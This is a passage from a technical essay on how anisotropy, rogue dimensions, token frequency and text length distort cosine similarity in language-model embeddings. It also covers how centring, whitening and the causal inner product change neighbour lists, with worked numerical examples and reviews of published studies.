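When the individual parts of a pair are unrelated (c = 0), the full vectors have a cosine of 0.90. The cosine is 0.95 when c = 0.5, and still 0.80 when the individual parts are exact opposites (c = −1). The offset therefore puts every cosine between 0.8 and 1, but a higher c still gives a higher cosine, so every neighbour list stays the same.

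The order is guaranteed only if the individual parts have equal lengths. An unrelated candidate whose individual part has a squared length of 0.1 has a cosine with x of 9/√(10 × 9.1) = 0.943, just above the 0.940 for an ordinary candidate with c = 0.4. Vectors close to the shared mean can move up every list this way and become hubs, which a later section covers.

A rogue dimension distorts cosine similarity more than a shared mean does, because its value differs from vector to vector. If x has a 3 in that coordinate and all individual parts have length 1, a candidate that also has a 3 but an unrelated individual part scores 9/10 = 0.90. A candidate with a 1 there and the same individual part as x scores (3 + 1)/(√10 × √2) = 0.89. The unrelated candidate scores higher because it matches x in the rogue coordinate, although the other candidate matches x in all the rest.

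### Measurements in trained models

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy, the mean cosine between random words, in each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. It also generally rose with depth in ELMo and BERT, though it was higher in BERT's next-to-last layer than in its last. It was near zero only in ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its characters and ignores the context.

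Ethayarajh used these averages as baselines, subtracting each layer's average from the similarities he reported for that layer. If a word's vectors from different sentences have a mean cosine of 0.95 and random words average 0.99, the word's vectors differ more than those of random words do, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that its representation stays much the same across sentences. Subtraction moves the zero point but doesn't restore the scale. In the offset example, a pair with c = 0.5 gets 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and one must also divide by 1 − 0.90 to recover 0.5.

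Neither step helps if a rogue dimension has changed the order. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for such dimensions by splitting the cosine into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

In layer 11 of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one coordinate out of 768 accounted for 99.6% of the mean cosine between 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer, the model's top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

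A coordinate that is large but constant would only add an offset. To tell the two cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinates, recomputed all the cosines and correlated them with the originals. The last column of the table gives r², the share of the variance in the original cosines that the new ones account for.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² without top three |
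|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | 0.99 |
| GPT-2, layer 8 | 0.46 | 38% | 67% | 0.80 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa, layer 11 | 0.70 | 67% | 95% | 0.32 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.05 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 98% | 0.02 |

In layer 8 of GPT-2, three coordinates account for two thirds of the mean cosine, but the other 765 still reproduce most of the differences between pairs, which is close to the harmless case. In layer 11 of BERT, the mean cosine is only slightly higher, but the remaining coordinates barely predict which pairs score high. The mean cosine alone does not show this difference between the two layers.

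The coordinates that dominate the cosine also had little effect on some models' predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted probabilities hardly changed. The values of these coordinates, called rogue dimensions, depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input.

They prefer to fix this by standardizing, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation so that every coordinate has the same variance. They tested it against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Agreement improved in nearly every layer of the four transformers, though not in BERT's early layers. After standardizing, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent loss of word meaning in late layers was largely an artifact of raw cosine similarity. Subtracting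 the mean alone wasn't enough for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because their rogue dimensions also have very high variance.

Rogue dimensions are easy to find only because they line up with the model's coordinates. Rotating the residual stream, as QuaRot does, can spread them over many coordinates. There may then be no single coordinate that stands out, and standardizing may do little, but the cosines are exactly as distorted as before. Checking the variance along principal components is safer because rotation doesn't change it.

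### Why unrelated vectors point the same way

The oldest explanation concerns the training loss and rare tokens. Let eᵢ be the output embedding of token i, h the final hidden state and pᵢ the token's predicted probability. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i}=(p_i-\delta_i)\,h$$

where δᵢ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. Training moves the correct token's embedding towards h and all the others away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all its updates push it away. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) recounts how the picture then changed. Gao and colleagues had described the embeddings in 2019 as a narrow cone, but in 2021 Biś and colleagues found them spread almost evenly around their own centre, which had moved away from the origin. For token embeddings, in other words,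 most of the anisotropy was an offset.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that the loss alone can't produce that offset. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients for all tokens add up to zero. Suppose a three-token vocabulary has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token is correct. Plain gradient descent moves the embeddings by amounts proportional to +0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, where h is the model's hidden state, so their mean doesn't change. But Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which is smaller for rare tokens. If that doubles the third token's step and leaves the other two the same, the sum becomes 0.5h − 0.3h − 0.4h = −0.2h, and the mean moves.

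Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this by making Adam use the same estimate for every token. Across nine combinations of model size (up to 760 million parameters) and dataset size, the length of the mean embedding fell from 63–82% of the average embedding length to 1–3%. The average correlation between cosines and human word ratings rose from 0.03–0.16 to 0.55–0.58. Since only the optimizer changed, this is good evidence that Adam causes the offset. The gain in correlation is larger than one would expect from removing a constant offset, probably because the offset varied between tokens. With ordinary Adam, rarer tokens had longer vectors, which probably means that they had larger offsets and that the cosines partly reflected word frequency.

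Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, finds that Adam, Adafactor and Lion shift the mean of the output matrix's rows, while gradient descent (with or without momentum), Shampoo and Muon don't. If the output matrix is separate from the input embeddings and has no weight decay, this shift doesn't affect the model's predictions, so a high mean cosine between the matrix's rows can come entirely from the optimizer.

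The size of the offset varies greatly between recent models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examined the input embeddings of six of them, ranging in size from 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The mean embedding of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a length of 21.99, about a hundred times that of the others. When the mean was not subtracted, related and random pairs both had high cosines, and the gap between them disappeared.

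Rare tokens are a less convincing cause of anisotropy in hidden states. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that models that read and predict characters or bytes were at least as anisotropic as ordinary language models, even though they have no long tail of rare words. Every layer of every speech transformer they tested had a mean cosine of at least 0.2. Most vision transformers were also anisotropic in some layers, but most convolutional image networks were not. These results suggest that the transformer architecture itself causes anisotropy.

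Godey and colleagues suspect that attention causes high cosines between representations. When they added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block, its attention became more concentrated on a few tokens. During BERT's training, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line while attention became more concentrated. Training may therefore produce the drift because concentrated attention is useful. But the two developed together, so this observation doesn't settle which one causes the other.

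A token's position also affects cosine, especially when the token comes first. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel found a mean cosine above 0.99 between tokens that came first in their inputs. For tokens elsewhere, the mean was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa, so the first position can't account for most of the anisotropy. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the similarity between first tokens to one layer, which abruptly amplifies the first token's hidden state and makes it nearly identical across inputs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that a different arrangement of the normalization steps can suppress these very large activations.

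One such activation can dominate a measure of anisotropy without affecting most cosines. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves a lower bound on the top direction's share of the total squared length. In its simplest form, the bound is M/(M + R), where M is one token's squared length and R is the sum of the others'. In a text of 128 tokens whose first token has a vector 100 times as long as each of the others, the share is at least 10,000/10,127, or 98.7%, even if the other 127 vectors have cosines near zero with each other. It is therefore wise to leave out the first token, or to scale the vectors to length 1, before computing the share.

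### Frequent words and long texts

Anisotropy also varies within a single space. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared BERT's cosines with human judgments of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. They counted a cosine above 0.8 as "same meaning" because that cut-off best fitted the training data. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the cut-off.

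The effect of frequency remained when Zhou and colleagues controlled for part of speech, word form and number of senses. They controlled for senses because frequent words tend to have more of them, which could explain a lower cosine. The effect also appeared in a second dataset, where people rated the similarity of two words in context from 1 to 10. Zhou and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences and found the smallest ball that contained all ten vectors. The ball's radius grew with the logarithm of the word's frequency, with a correlation of 0.62.

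The offset example shows why more spread could lower the cosine. If the shared mean still has squared length 9 but the individual parts of frequent words have squared length 4, two frequent words with c = 0.5 score (9 + 2)/13 = 0.85, less than the 0.90 of two unrelated rare words. No simple correction seems to fix this. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to the cosine in a linear prediction of human ratings, the explained variance rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

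*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports that static vectors for words of similar frequency also lie closer together than the words' meanings warrant.

For whole texts, length has a similar influence. Many people represent a text by mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of its tokens. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's vector as a shared mean plus independent noise. Averaging n tokens leaves the mean alone and divides the noise's squared length by n. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens this gives

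$$\cos\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}$$

where ρ is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the mean. If ρ is 9, two single tokens average 0.10, two texts of 10 tokens 0.53, and two texts of 100 tokens 0.92. None of this involves any similarity in content. Real tokens in a text are not independent, so the cosine should rise more slowly than the formula predicts.

Mitra and Kumar looked for the effect in four code models, using 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had found that the other languages' representations were close to Python's. The ratio of the shortest solution's token count to the longest's accounted for 52–75% of the variation in how close they were. For translated sentences in the language model Mistral-7B, the length ratio accounted for 23% of the variation in cosine for French and English, and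 33% for German and English.

However, their explanation of Python's central position has the sign wrong. They argue that Python's short token sequences inflate its cosines, but by their own formula shorter sequences have lower cosines. The regressions show that length matters a great deal, but they don't show that Python looks central because its code is compact.

Liu and Shu tested the effect of length more cleanly by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments, each at least 150 words long, to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With DeBERTa, the mean cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. Models trained to compare sentences can also show this rise. The mean rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with one such model, BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with another, mpnet.

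An effect of this size can produce a false finding. A study by Liu reported that comments by conservatives on one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, relative to comments by liberals on another forum. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, regardless of topic, date or author. The replacements reproduced 81% of the difference.

### When another measure ranks better

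In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) asked when these distortions are bad enough to justify replacing the cosine with another measure. He compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, from small sentence models to language models with seven billion parameters, using sentence pairs from seven datasets with human labels for similarity, paraphrase or entailment. His main measure of anisotropy is the share of variance in the most variable coordinate. This share was above 1% in nine encoders, which he calls crowded.

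On the other ten encoders, the best alternative improved the average correlation with human labels by only 0.001, from 0.602 with cosine. On the crowded encoders, the correlation was only 0.324 with cosine, and the best alternative added 0.055, a relative gain of about 20%. One rank-based measure gave nearly all of this gain. It replaces each entry of a vector with its rank among the entries and correlates the ranks, so a giant coordinate counts only as the largest.

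| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Top coordinate's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

E5-large is a real example of the offset case. Its random pairs have an average cosine of 0.70, higher than those of Qwen2.5-7B, but no single coordinate dominates its variance. It is also among the models for which replacing cosine with another measure gains nothing, while on Qwen2.5-7B the best alternative gained 0.067.

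Parupudi tested whether the dominant directions were responsible by removing the top ten principal directions from each crowded encoder. The alternatives lost 87% of their advantage, compared with 10% when he removed ten random directions instead. The advantage therefore depends mostly on the top directions, although removing them also discards any meaning they carry.

Even with the gain from the rank-based measure, crowded encoders stayed far below the others. Ranks also depend on the coordinate axes, which are partly arbitrary in a residual stream, so the measure is a useful check on cosine similarity there, but a poor replacement for it.

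### Scoring a neighbour against matched pairs

For a given neighbour list, the remedy is to measure what unrelated pairs score and report each neighbour relative to them:

1. Take the baseline vectors from the same model and layer, and construct them in the same way as the vectors on the list.
2. Pair them at random, matching the pairs to the neighbours on whatever else affects the cosine: word frequency, position in the input, or text length.
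3. Report the whole distribution of their cosines, or at least its mean and standard deviation.
4. Give each neighbour's score as the fraction of baseline pairs that reach it.

The spread of the baseline matters as much as its mean. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) found that cosines between vocabulary items follow a bell curve around a non-zero mean in most text-embedding models, so a normal distribution is a reasonable first guess. Suppose unrelated pairs average 0.90 and a neighbour scores 0.95. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the neighbour is five standard deviations above the mean, and the expected number of unrelated vectors scoring at least 0.95 among 16,384 candidates is about 0.005. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the neighbour is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected number is about 100.

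Nearest neighbours come from the far tail of the distribution, where the bell curve is least reliable, so it is better to count how many actual baseline pairs have a higher cosine. This takes a large sample, because a neighbour with a higher cosine than all of 1,000 baseline pairs can only be placed roughly in the top 0.1%. Among 16,384 unrelated candidates, about 16 would be in the top 0.1% by chance. A million pairs take little time to compute and allow a much stricter comparison.

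Comparing every score in a list with the same baseline doesn't change their order, but comparing each score with a baseline matched to its pair can. In the frequency example, two related frequent words scored 0.85 and two unrelated rare words scored 0.90. Unrelated frequent words would average only 9/13 ≈ 0.69, so the related pair is about 0.16 above its baseline, while the rare pair is exactly at its baseline. Matched baselines can't fix a space like BERT's layer 11, where one coordinate determines most of the ranking. In that case, the cosine itself has to be changed to give that coordinate less weight.

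## Centring, whitening and other inner products

Most of the usual ways to correct the cosine amount to choosing a new inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors. Given a symmetric matrix M that sets how much each direction counts, the cosine becomes

$$\cos_M(x,y)=\frac{x^\top M\,y}{\sqrt{x^\top M\,x}\,\sqrt{y^\top M\,y}}$$

When M is the identity matrix I, this is the ordinary cosine. In the table, μ is the mean of the collection of vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i, and uᵢ is the i-th principal component, scaled to length 1. All the corrections except the last start by subtracting μ.

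| Correction | Formula | Assumption | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | M = I | The average vector is of no interest | Whatever the whole collection has in common |
| Standardizing | M = diag(1/σᵢ²) | The dominant directions line up with coordinates | Differences in scale that the network uses |
| Removing the top m components | M = I − Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ uᵢuᵢᵀ | The most variable directions are a nuisance | Any meaning in those directions |
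| Whitening | M = Σ⁻¹ | Every direction deserves equal weight | Broad groupings; signal in directions that whitening shrinks |
| Recalibration | f(cos), with f increasing | One curve suits all pairs | Nothing in the ranking, and it repairs nothing there either |

Centring is the mildest correction, but the mean depends on which vectors are in the collection. If they all come from sentences about bridges, subtracting their mean removes "bridge" itself. Yao and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the cosines between centred activations. Differences between activations already have this property, because (a − μ) − (b − μ) = a − b, so centring the activations leaves steering vectors and difference-in-means directions unchanged.

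Removing the top components is riskier. Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that evening out static word vectors improved results on word similarity, sentence similarity and analogies, according to *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024). But later work by Rajaee and Pilehvar found that dominant dimensions sometimes hold linguistic knowledge. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) gives an example from language models. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech using only a tenth of the directions in the space, either those in which the output matrix's rows vary most or those in which they vary least. On English text, the high-variance tenth did better in six of eight models, by 2 to 5 percentage points, and the low-variance tenth did better in the other two, both from the Qwen 2.5 family.

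A more targeted option is to remove only directions with a known nuisance meaning. Li, Michaud and colleagues did this for SAE features in *The Geometry of Concepts*. Projecting out "distractor" directions, such as word length, greatly improved the parallelograms that features form, such as the classic one of man, woman, king and queen. This method assumes less than removing the directions of greatest variance, but it requires knowing the distractors in advance.

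Recalibration leaves the vectors unchanged and converts each cosine into another number, either by a fixed rescaling, as in the offset example, or by an increasing curve fitted to human similarity ratings. This makes scores easier to read, but it can't reverse the order of two neighbours, though a flat stretch in the curve can turn a difference into a tie. A strictly increasing curve creates no ties, so it also leaves the rank correlation with human ratings unchanged.

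### A neighbour that changes

Suppose that a centred collection has the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}17&15\\15&17\end{pmatrix}$$

and that x = (5, 3), y = (7, 9) and z = (7, 1). The vectors vary mostly along (1, 1) and much less along (1, −1). Written as multiples of these two directions, x is 4 and 1, y is 8 and −1, and z is 4 and 3. The multiples have standard deviations of 4 and 1 and no correlation, so whitening divides the first by 4 and leaves the second alone. This gives (1, 1) for x, (2, −1) for y and (1, 3) for z.

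| Correction | cos(x, y) | cos(x, z) | Nearest to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 0.93 | 0.92 | y |
| Standardizing | 0.93 | 0.92 | y |
| Removing the top component | −1 | 1 | z |
| Whitening | 0.32 | 0.89 | z |

Standardizing has no effect because both coordinates have a variance of 17. The dominant direction runs diagonally between the two coordinate axes, as it might after a rotation of the residual stream.

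We can't tell from the arithmetic whether y or z is the better neighbour, because that depends on what the direction (1, 1) represents. Whitening has removed a nuisance if this direction separates full stops from other tokens, but it has hidden the main thing that the vectors represent if the direction separates legal from medical texts.

### What whitening gains and what it costs

Whitening has one real advantage over the other corrections: it removes the arbitrariness that comes from function-preserving changes of coordinates. If an invertible matrix A transforms all the vectors, their covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, and

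$$(Ax)^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Ay)=x^\top\Sigma^{-1}y$$

Whitened cosines are therefore the same in every version of the coordinates, even for attention keys, where ordinary cosines can change freely. Whitening methods differ only by a rotation, so they all give the same cosines.

The drawback of whitening is that it gives noise as much weight as signal. Suppose every direction carries an error of about 0.1. That error is a fortieth of the spread in a direction with a standard deviation of 4, but all of the spread in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. After whitening, both directions count equally. The usual remedy is to replace Σ with Σ + τI, where τ is a small positive number. This limits how much whitening can amplify the directions with the least variance, and a very large τ brings back the ordinary cosine. However, the whitened cosines then depend somewhat on the coordinates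 again.

Whitening also fails when there are too few vectors. Centred vectors always sum to zero. If n of them have no other linear dependence, which is typical when n is smaller than the number of dimensions, whitening them by their own covariance gives every pair the same cosine, −1/(n − 1). For 500 concept directions in 2,304 dimensions, that cosine is −1/499, and rounding error determines each vector's nearest neighbour. The covariance has to come from a much larger collection, such as activations on ordinary text or the rows of the output matrix.

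### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give a reason for one kind of whitening. They define a concept as something about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. For example, changing "king" to "queen" changes male to female, and changing "king" to "roi" changes English to French. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. Sex and English-or-French are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-or-French and English-or-Russian aren't, because no word can be both French and Russian.

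Each concept has two directions. Let γ(y) be the output vector of token y, meaning its row in the output matrix, and let h be the final hidden state, so that the token's score is h·γ(y). On the output side, the differences γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") should be parallel, and their common direction is γ_W for the concept W. On the hidden-state side, h_W is the direction that one adds to make female words likelier without changing the odds for separable concepts, such as French against English. For any concept Z that is separable from W, this means

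$$h_W\cdot\gamma_W>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_W\cdot\gamma_Z=0$$

These conditions involve only products between one side and the other, which training fixes. But training doesn't determine an inner product within either side, because changes of coordinates that preserve the model's function can alter the angle between γ_W and γ_Z.

Park and colleagues therefore add the principle that separable concepts should be orthogonal. They call an inner product causal if γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for every pair of separable concepts W and Z. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, then h_W = Mγ_W up to length, so M turns the direction for reading a concept into the direction for changing it.

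To find M, they make a statistical assumption. Learning that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. So for a random output vector γ, the numbers h_W·γ and h_Z·γ should be uncorrelated:

$$h_W^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,h_Z=0$$

Substituting Mγ_W and Mγ_Z for the two hidden-state directions gives γ_WᵀM Cov(γ) Mγ_Z = 0. If M is the inverse of Cov(γ), the middle collapses to M, and the condition becomes the orthogonality we started with. The causal inner product of two output-side directions is then

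$$\langle\gamma_W,\gamma_Z\rangle_C=\gamma_W^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma_Z$$

which amounts to whitening by the covariance of the output vectors.

Cov(γ)⁻¹ is only one of many solutions. Requiring separable concepts to be orthogonal leaves d positive numbers free, one for each concept in a full set of d separable ones, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing them. Using Cov(γ)⁻¹ amounts to giving every concept the same variance across the vocabulary. The choice doesn't affect the right angles between separable concepts, but it affects cosines between vectors that combine several of them. Suppose two words have coordinates (1, 1) and (1, −1) along two separable concepts, much like "queen" and "king" along royalty and sex. If the concepts have weights m₁ and m₂, the words' cosine is (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), which can be anything between −1 and 1. The causal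 principle by itself therefore doesn't determine which words are neighbours, which is the same problem as in the recommender.

Users of the causal inner product can also easily apply the wrong matrix. For hidden-state directions, such as steering vectors added at the last layer, the matching inner product is hᵀCov(γ)h′, which uses the covariance rather than its inverse. Adding h to the final hidden state changes the score of token y by h·γ(y), so the cosine of h and h′ under Cov(γ) is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the score changes that the two directions produce.

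### Tests of the causal inner product

Park and colleagues tested their theory on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using pairs of words that differ in one concept. They report that separable concepts are nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and that directions built from the word pairs can be used both to measure concepts and to change them.

Llama 2 is a poor model for distinguishing the causal inner product from the ordinary one. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, examined the centred token matrices of the 7B and 13B chat versions. Apart from the most extreme 1% at each end, the singular values of these matrices lie in a narrow range. If they were all equal, whitening would only rescale the space, leaving every cosine unchanged. Nguyen and Leng also estimated directions for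 truthfulness and utility with both a plain and a whitened norm and got nearly the same results. This is weaker evidence, because both estimates average the same activation differences, only with different weights.

An experiment on Gemma 2 2B provides stronger evidence for whitening. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built an SAE in which each broad feature has its own set of narrower ones. As a small test, they trained it on the model's output matrix, after discarding about 70,000 rare or meaningless tokens from the vocabulary of 256,128. With the whitened matrix, the features for "Queen" included one for words like "king", one for words like "lady" and one for tokens that begin with "qu". Without whitening, the researchers could see no coherent meaning in the features.

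This difference is large enough to take seriously, even though it rests on selected examples judged by eye and untuned settings. But an SAE's loss measures squared distance, so in an unwhitened space the few directions with the most variance dominate training. Any method that reduces their influence might have helped. The comparison doesn't show that the gain comes from causal structure, because it has no version with only the mean or the top components removed.

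### Right angles that cost nothing

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening produces near-orthogonality whether or not the concepts are meaningful. They mainly criticise a follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". The extended theory predicts, for example, that the direction for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal".

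Golechha and colleagues used the follow-up's code and settings but replaced the animals with five nonsense categories, each of roughly a hundred unrelated objects. The same right angles appeared, and they also appeared when the output matrix was random and untrained. In another test, joy and sadness were orthogonal, although Golechha and colleagues think they should point in opposite directions. I give this result less weight than the other two because opposites often have similar word vectors.

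A toy example shows why this happens. Take six tokens in six dimensions, a to f, whose vectors are orthogonal and have length 1 after whitening. Declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is also a "lant". If the direction for bleggs is the average p = (a + b + c)/3, then

$$p\cdot(a-p)=\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0$$

so an invented hierarchy satisfies the prediction exactly. (Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors without dividing by 3, which breaks this particular relation.)

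Real vocabularies have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all of them orthogonal. It does fix how far they are from orthogonal on average. Let the rows of Z be n whitened vectors in d dimensions, so that ZᵀZ = nI. The squared dot products over all ordered pairs, including each vector with itself, then add up to n²d, whatever the tokens mean. If the vectors also have equal lengths, the mean squared cosine between different tokens is

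$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}$$

For Gemma 2 2B, with 256,128 tokens and 2,304 dimensions, this gives a typical size of 0.0207, compared with 0.0208 for random directions. No set of that many vectors in that space could have a lower average. We can therefore learn about language only from the pairs that depart from the average, not from the near-orthogonality of the whitened vocabulary as a whole.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept this and study departures from it. In Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, they computed a direction, such as English to French, for each of the 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages. Under the causal inner product, most directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal.

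The critics' point applies even to this pattern. Let e, f and g be orthogonal vectors of length 1 for English, French and German. The cosine between f − e and g − e is 1/2, while two directions with no shared language have a cosine of zero. Any eight orthogonal vectors would produce the same pattern of large and small values, even if they had nothing to do with languages. Only the deviations from this pattern are informative, and Marinov and colleagues found that they follow known linguistic relationships. They base this finding on a map of the cosines. Counting the matches and comparing the result with the count for shuffled language labels would make it more convincing.

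### Where concept directions lie

Acharya and colleagues tried to use the causal inner product to carry concept directions from one language to another. They rotated one space onto the other and expected the rotation to work better after whitening. As a control, they whitened with fake covariance matrices that had the real variances but random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of the 68 cases and fake whitening did so in 51.0%. The average improvement was about 0.001 for both. So the directions in the real covariance matrix contributed nothing to this task, and any effect of whitening there comes from damping large variances. However, the result applies to the inverse covariance, while the theory calls for the covariance itself with hidden states.

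They then examined where concept directions lie relative to the output matrix, using difference-in-means directions from the final layer for 27 concepts, each with between 4 and 228 word pairs. In all 17 models, the high-variance directions held a smaller share of the concept directions' squared length than of the variance. This is also true of random directions, because their squared length is spread evenly across directions and the variance is not. In 13 of the 17 models, concept directions lay more in the low-variance directions than random ones did; the exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. SAE features and probes also lay more towards the low-variance directions in the few models tested.

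Differences between output vectors showed the opposite pattern. In the four models that Acharya and colleagues tested, concept pairs such as "king" and "queen" differed more in high-variance directions than random pairs of tokens did. This contrast between the two sides is expected under the theory of Park and colleagues, although Acharya and colleagues present it as a discovery. If h_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, the hidden-state direction is the output-side direction with each component divided by its variance. With variances of 4 and 1, for example, an output-side direction (2, 1) has 80% of its squared length in the high-variance direction, while the matching hidden-state direction, (0.5, 1), has only 20%.

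Someone who corrects a neighbour list by keeping only the top principal components of the output matrix may discard much of the information that distinguishes concepts in the hidden states. Whitening amplifies the low-variance directions where that information tends to lie, but it also amplifies the noise in them.

### Is an even spread worth having?

Whitening makes the variance equal in every direction, a property called isotropy. Researchers disagree about whether isotropy is desirable. Mickus and colleagues sort the evidence by task. Isotropy has helped with word and sentence similarity, search and matching across languages, all of which need a graded ranking. It has hurt text clustering, and the results for fine-tuned classifiers are mixed. One study found that reducing isotropy during fine-tuning improved results on many tasks.

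Their explanation is that isotropy conflicts with clustering. A good clustering puts vectors with the same label close together, which leaves some directions with little variance. To test this, they trained sentence and word embeddings directly on four classification tasks. During training, the embeddings formed tighter clusters and became less isotropic. The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.81 for the sentiment of film reviews to −0.98 for broad categories of word meaning.

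A set of points can have well-defined clusters and also be isotropic, contrary to a further claim by Mickus and colleagues. For example, four tight clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are clearly separated, yet the variance is the same in both directions and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Their proof fails because it drops the denominator of a cosine, a simplification they mention among their limitations. Without the denominator, points count as more isotropic when they are all moved further apart, even if they are spread no more evenly.

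Spreading variance evenly across directions conflicts with tight clustering when there are fewer clusters than dimensions. After centring, c very tight clusters can vary in at most c − 1 directions, so two sentiment classes in 384 dimensions must have uneven variance. Suppose the line between the two classes holds half of the total variance, and the rest is unrelated variation spread over the other directions. Two vectors from the same class then have an average cosine of about 0.5. Whitening gives all 384 directions equal variance, so the average cosine falls to about 1/384, or 0.003. A neighbour list that had grouped reviews by sentiment would now hardly reflect it. A language model's thousands of finer groupings need not be obscured in this way, since there are enough of them to vary in every direction.

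Whitening equalises variances and removes correlations, but the cloud of vectors can still have a distinctive shape. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) looked for this shape with independent component analysis, which rotates whitened vectors until their coordinates are as independent as possible. Many of the resulting axes had a clear meaning. For example, "Ferrari" had large values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things. They analysed word vectors for seven languages separately and found closely matching axes. Rotation doesn't change cosines, so two words with large values on the same axes are still close after whitening alone.

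### Choosing an inner product

A neighbour list should state the inner product that produced it, including the mean and covariance, the vectors they were computed from, the value of τ, and whether the cosine used the covariance or its inverse. Yao and colleagues argue that stating the inner product makes the dispute between Park and colleagues and their critics more precise, because the question becomes which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. The choice of inner product then needs a reason.

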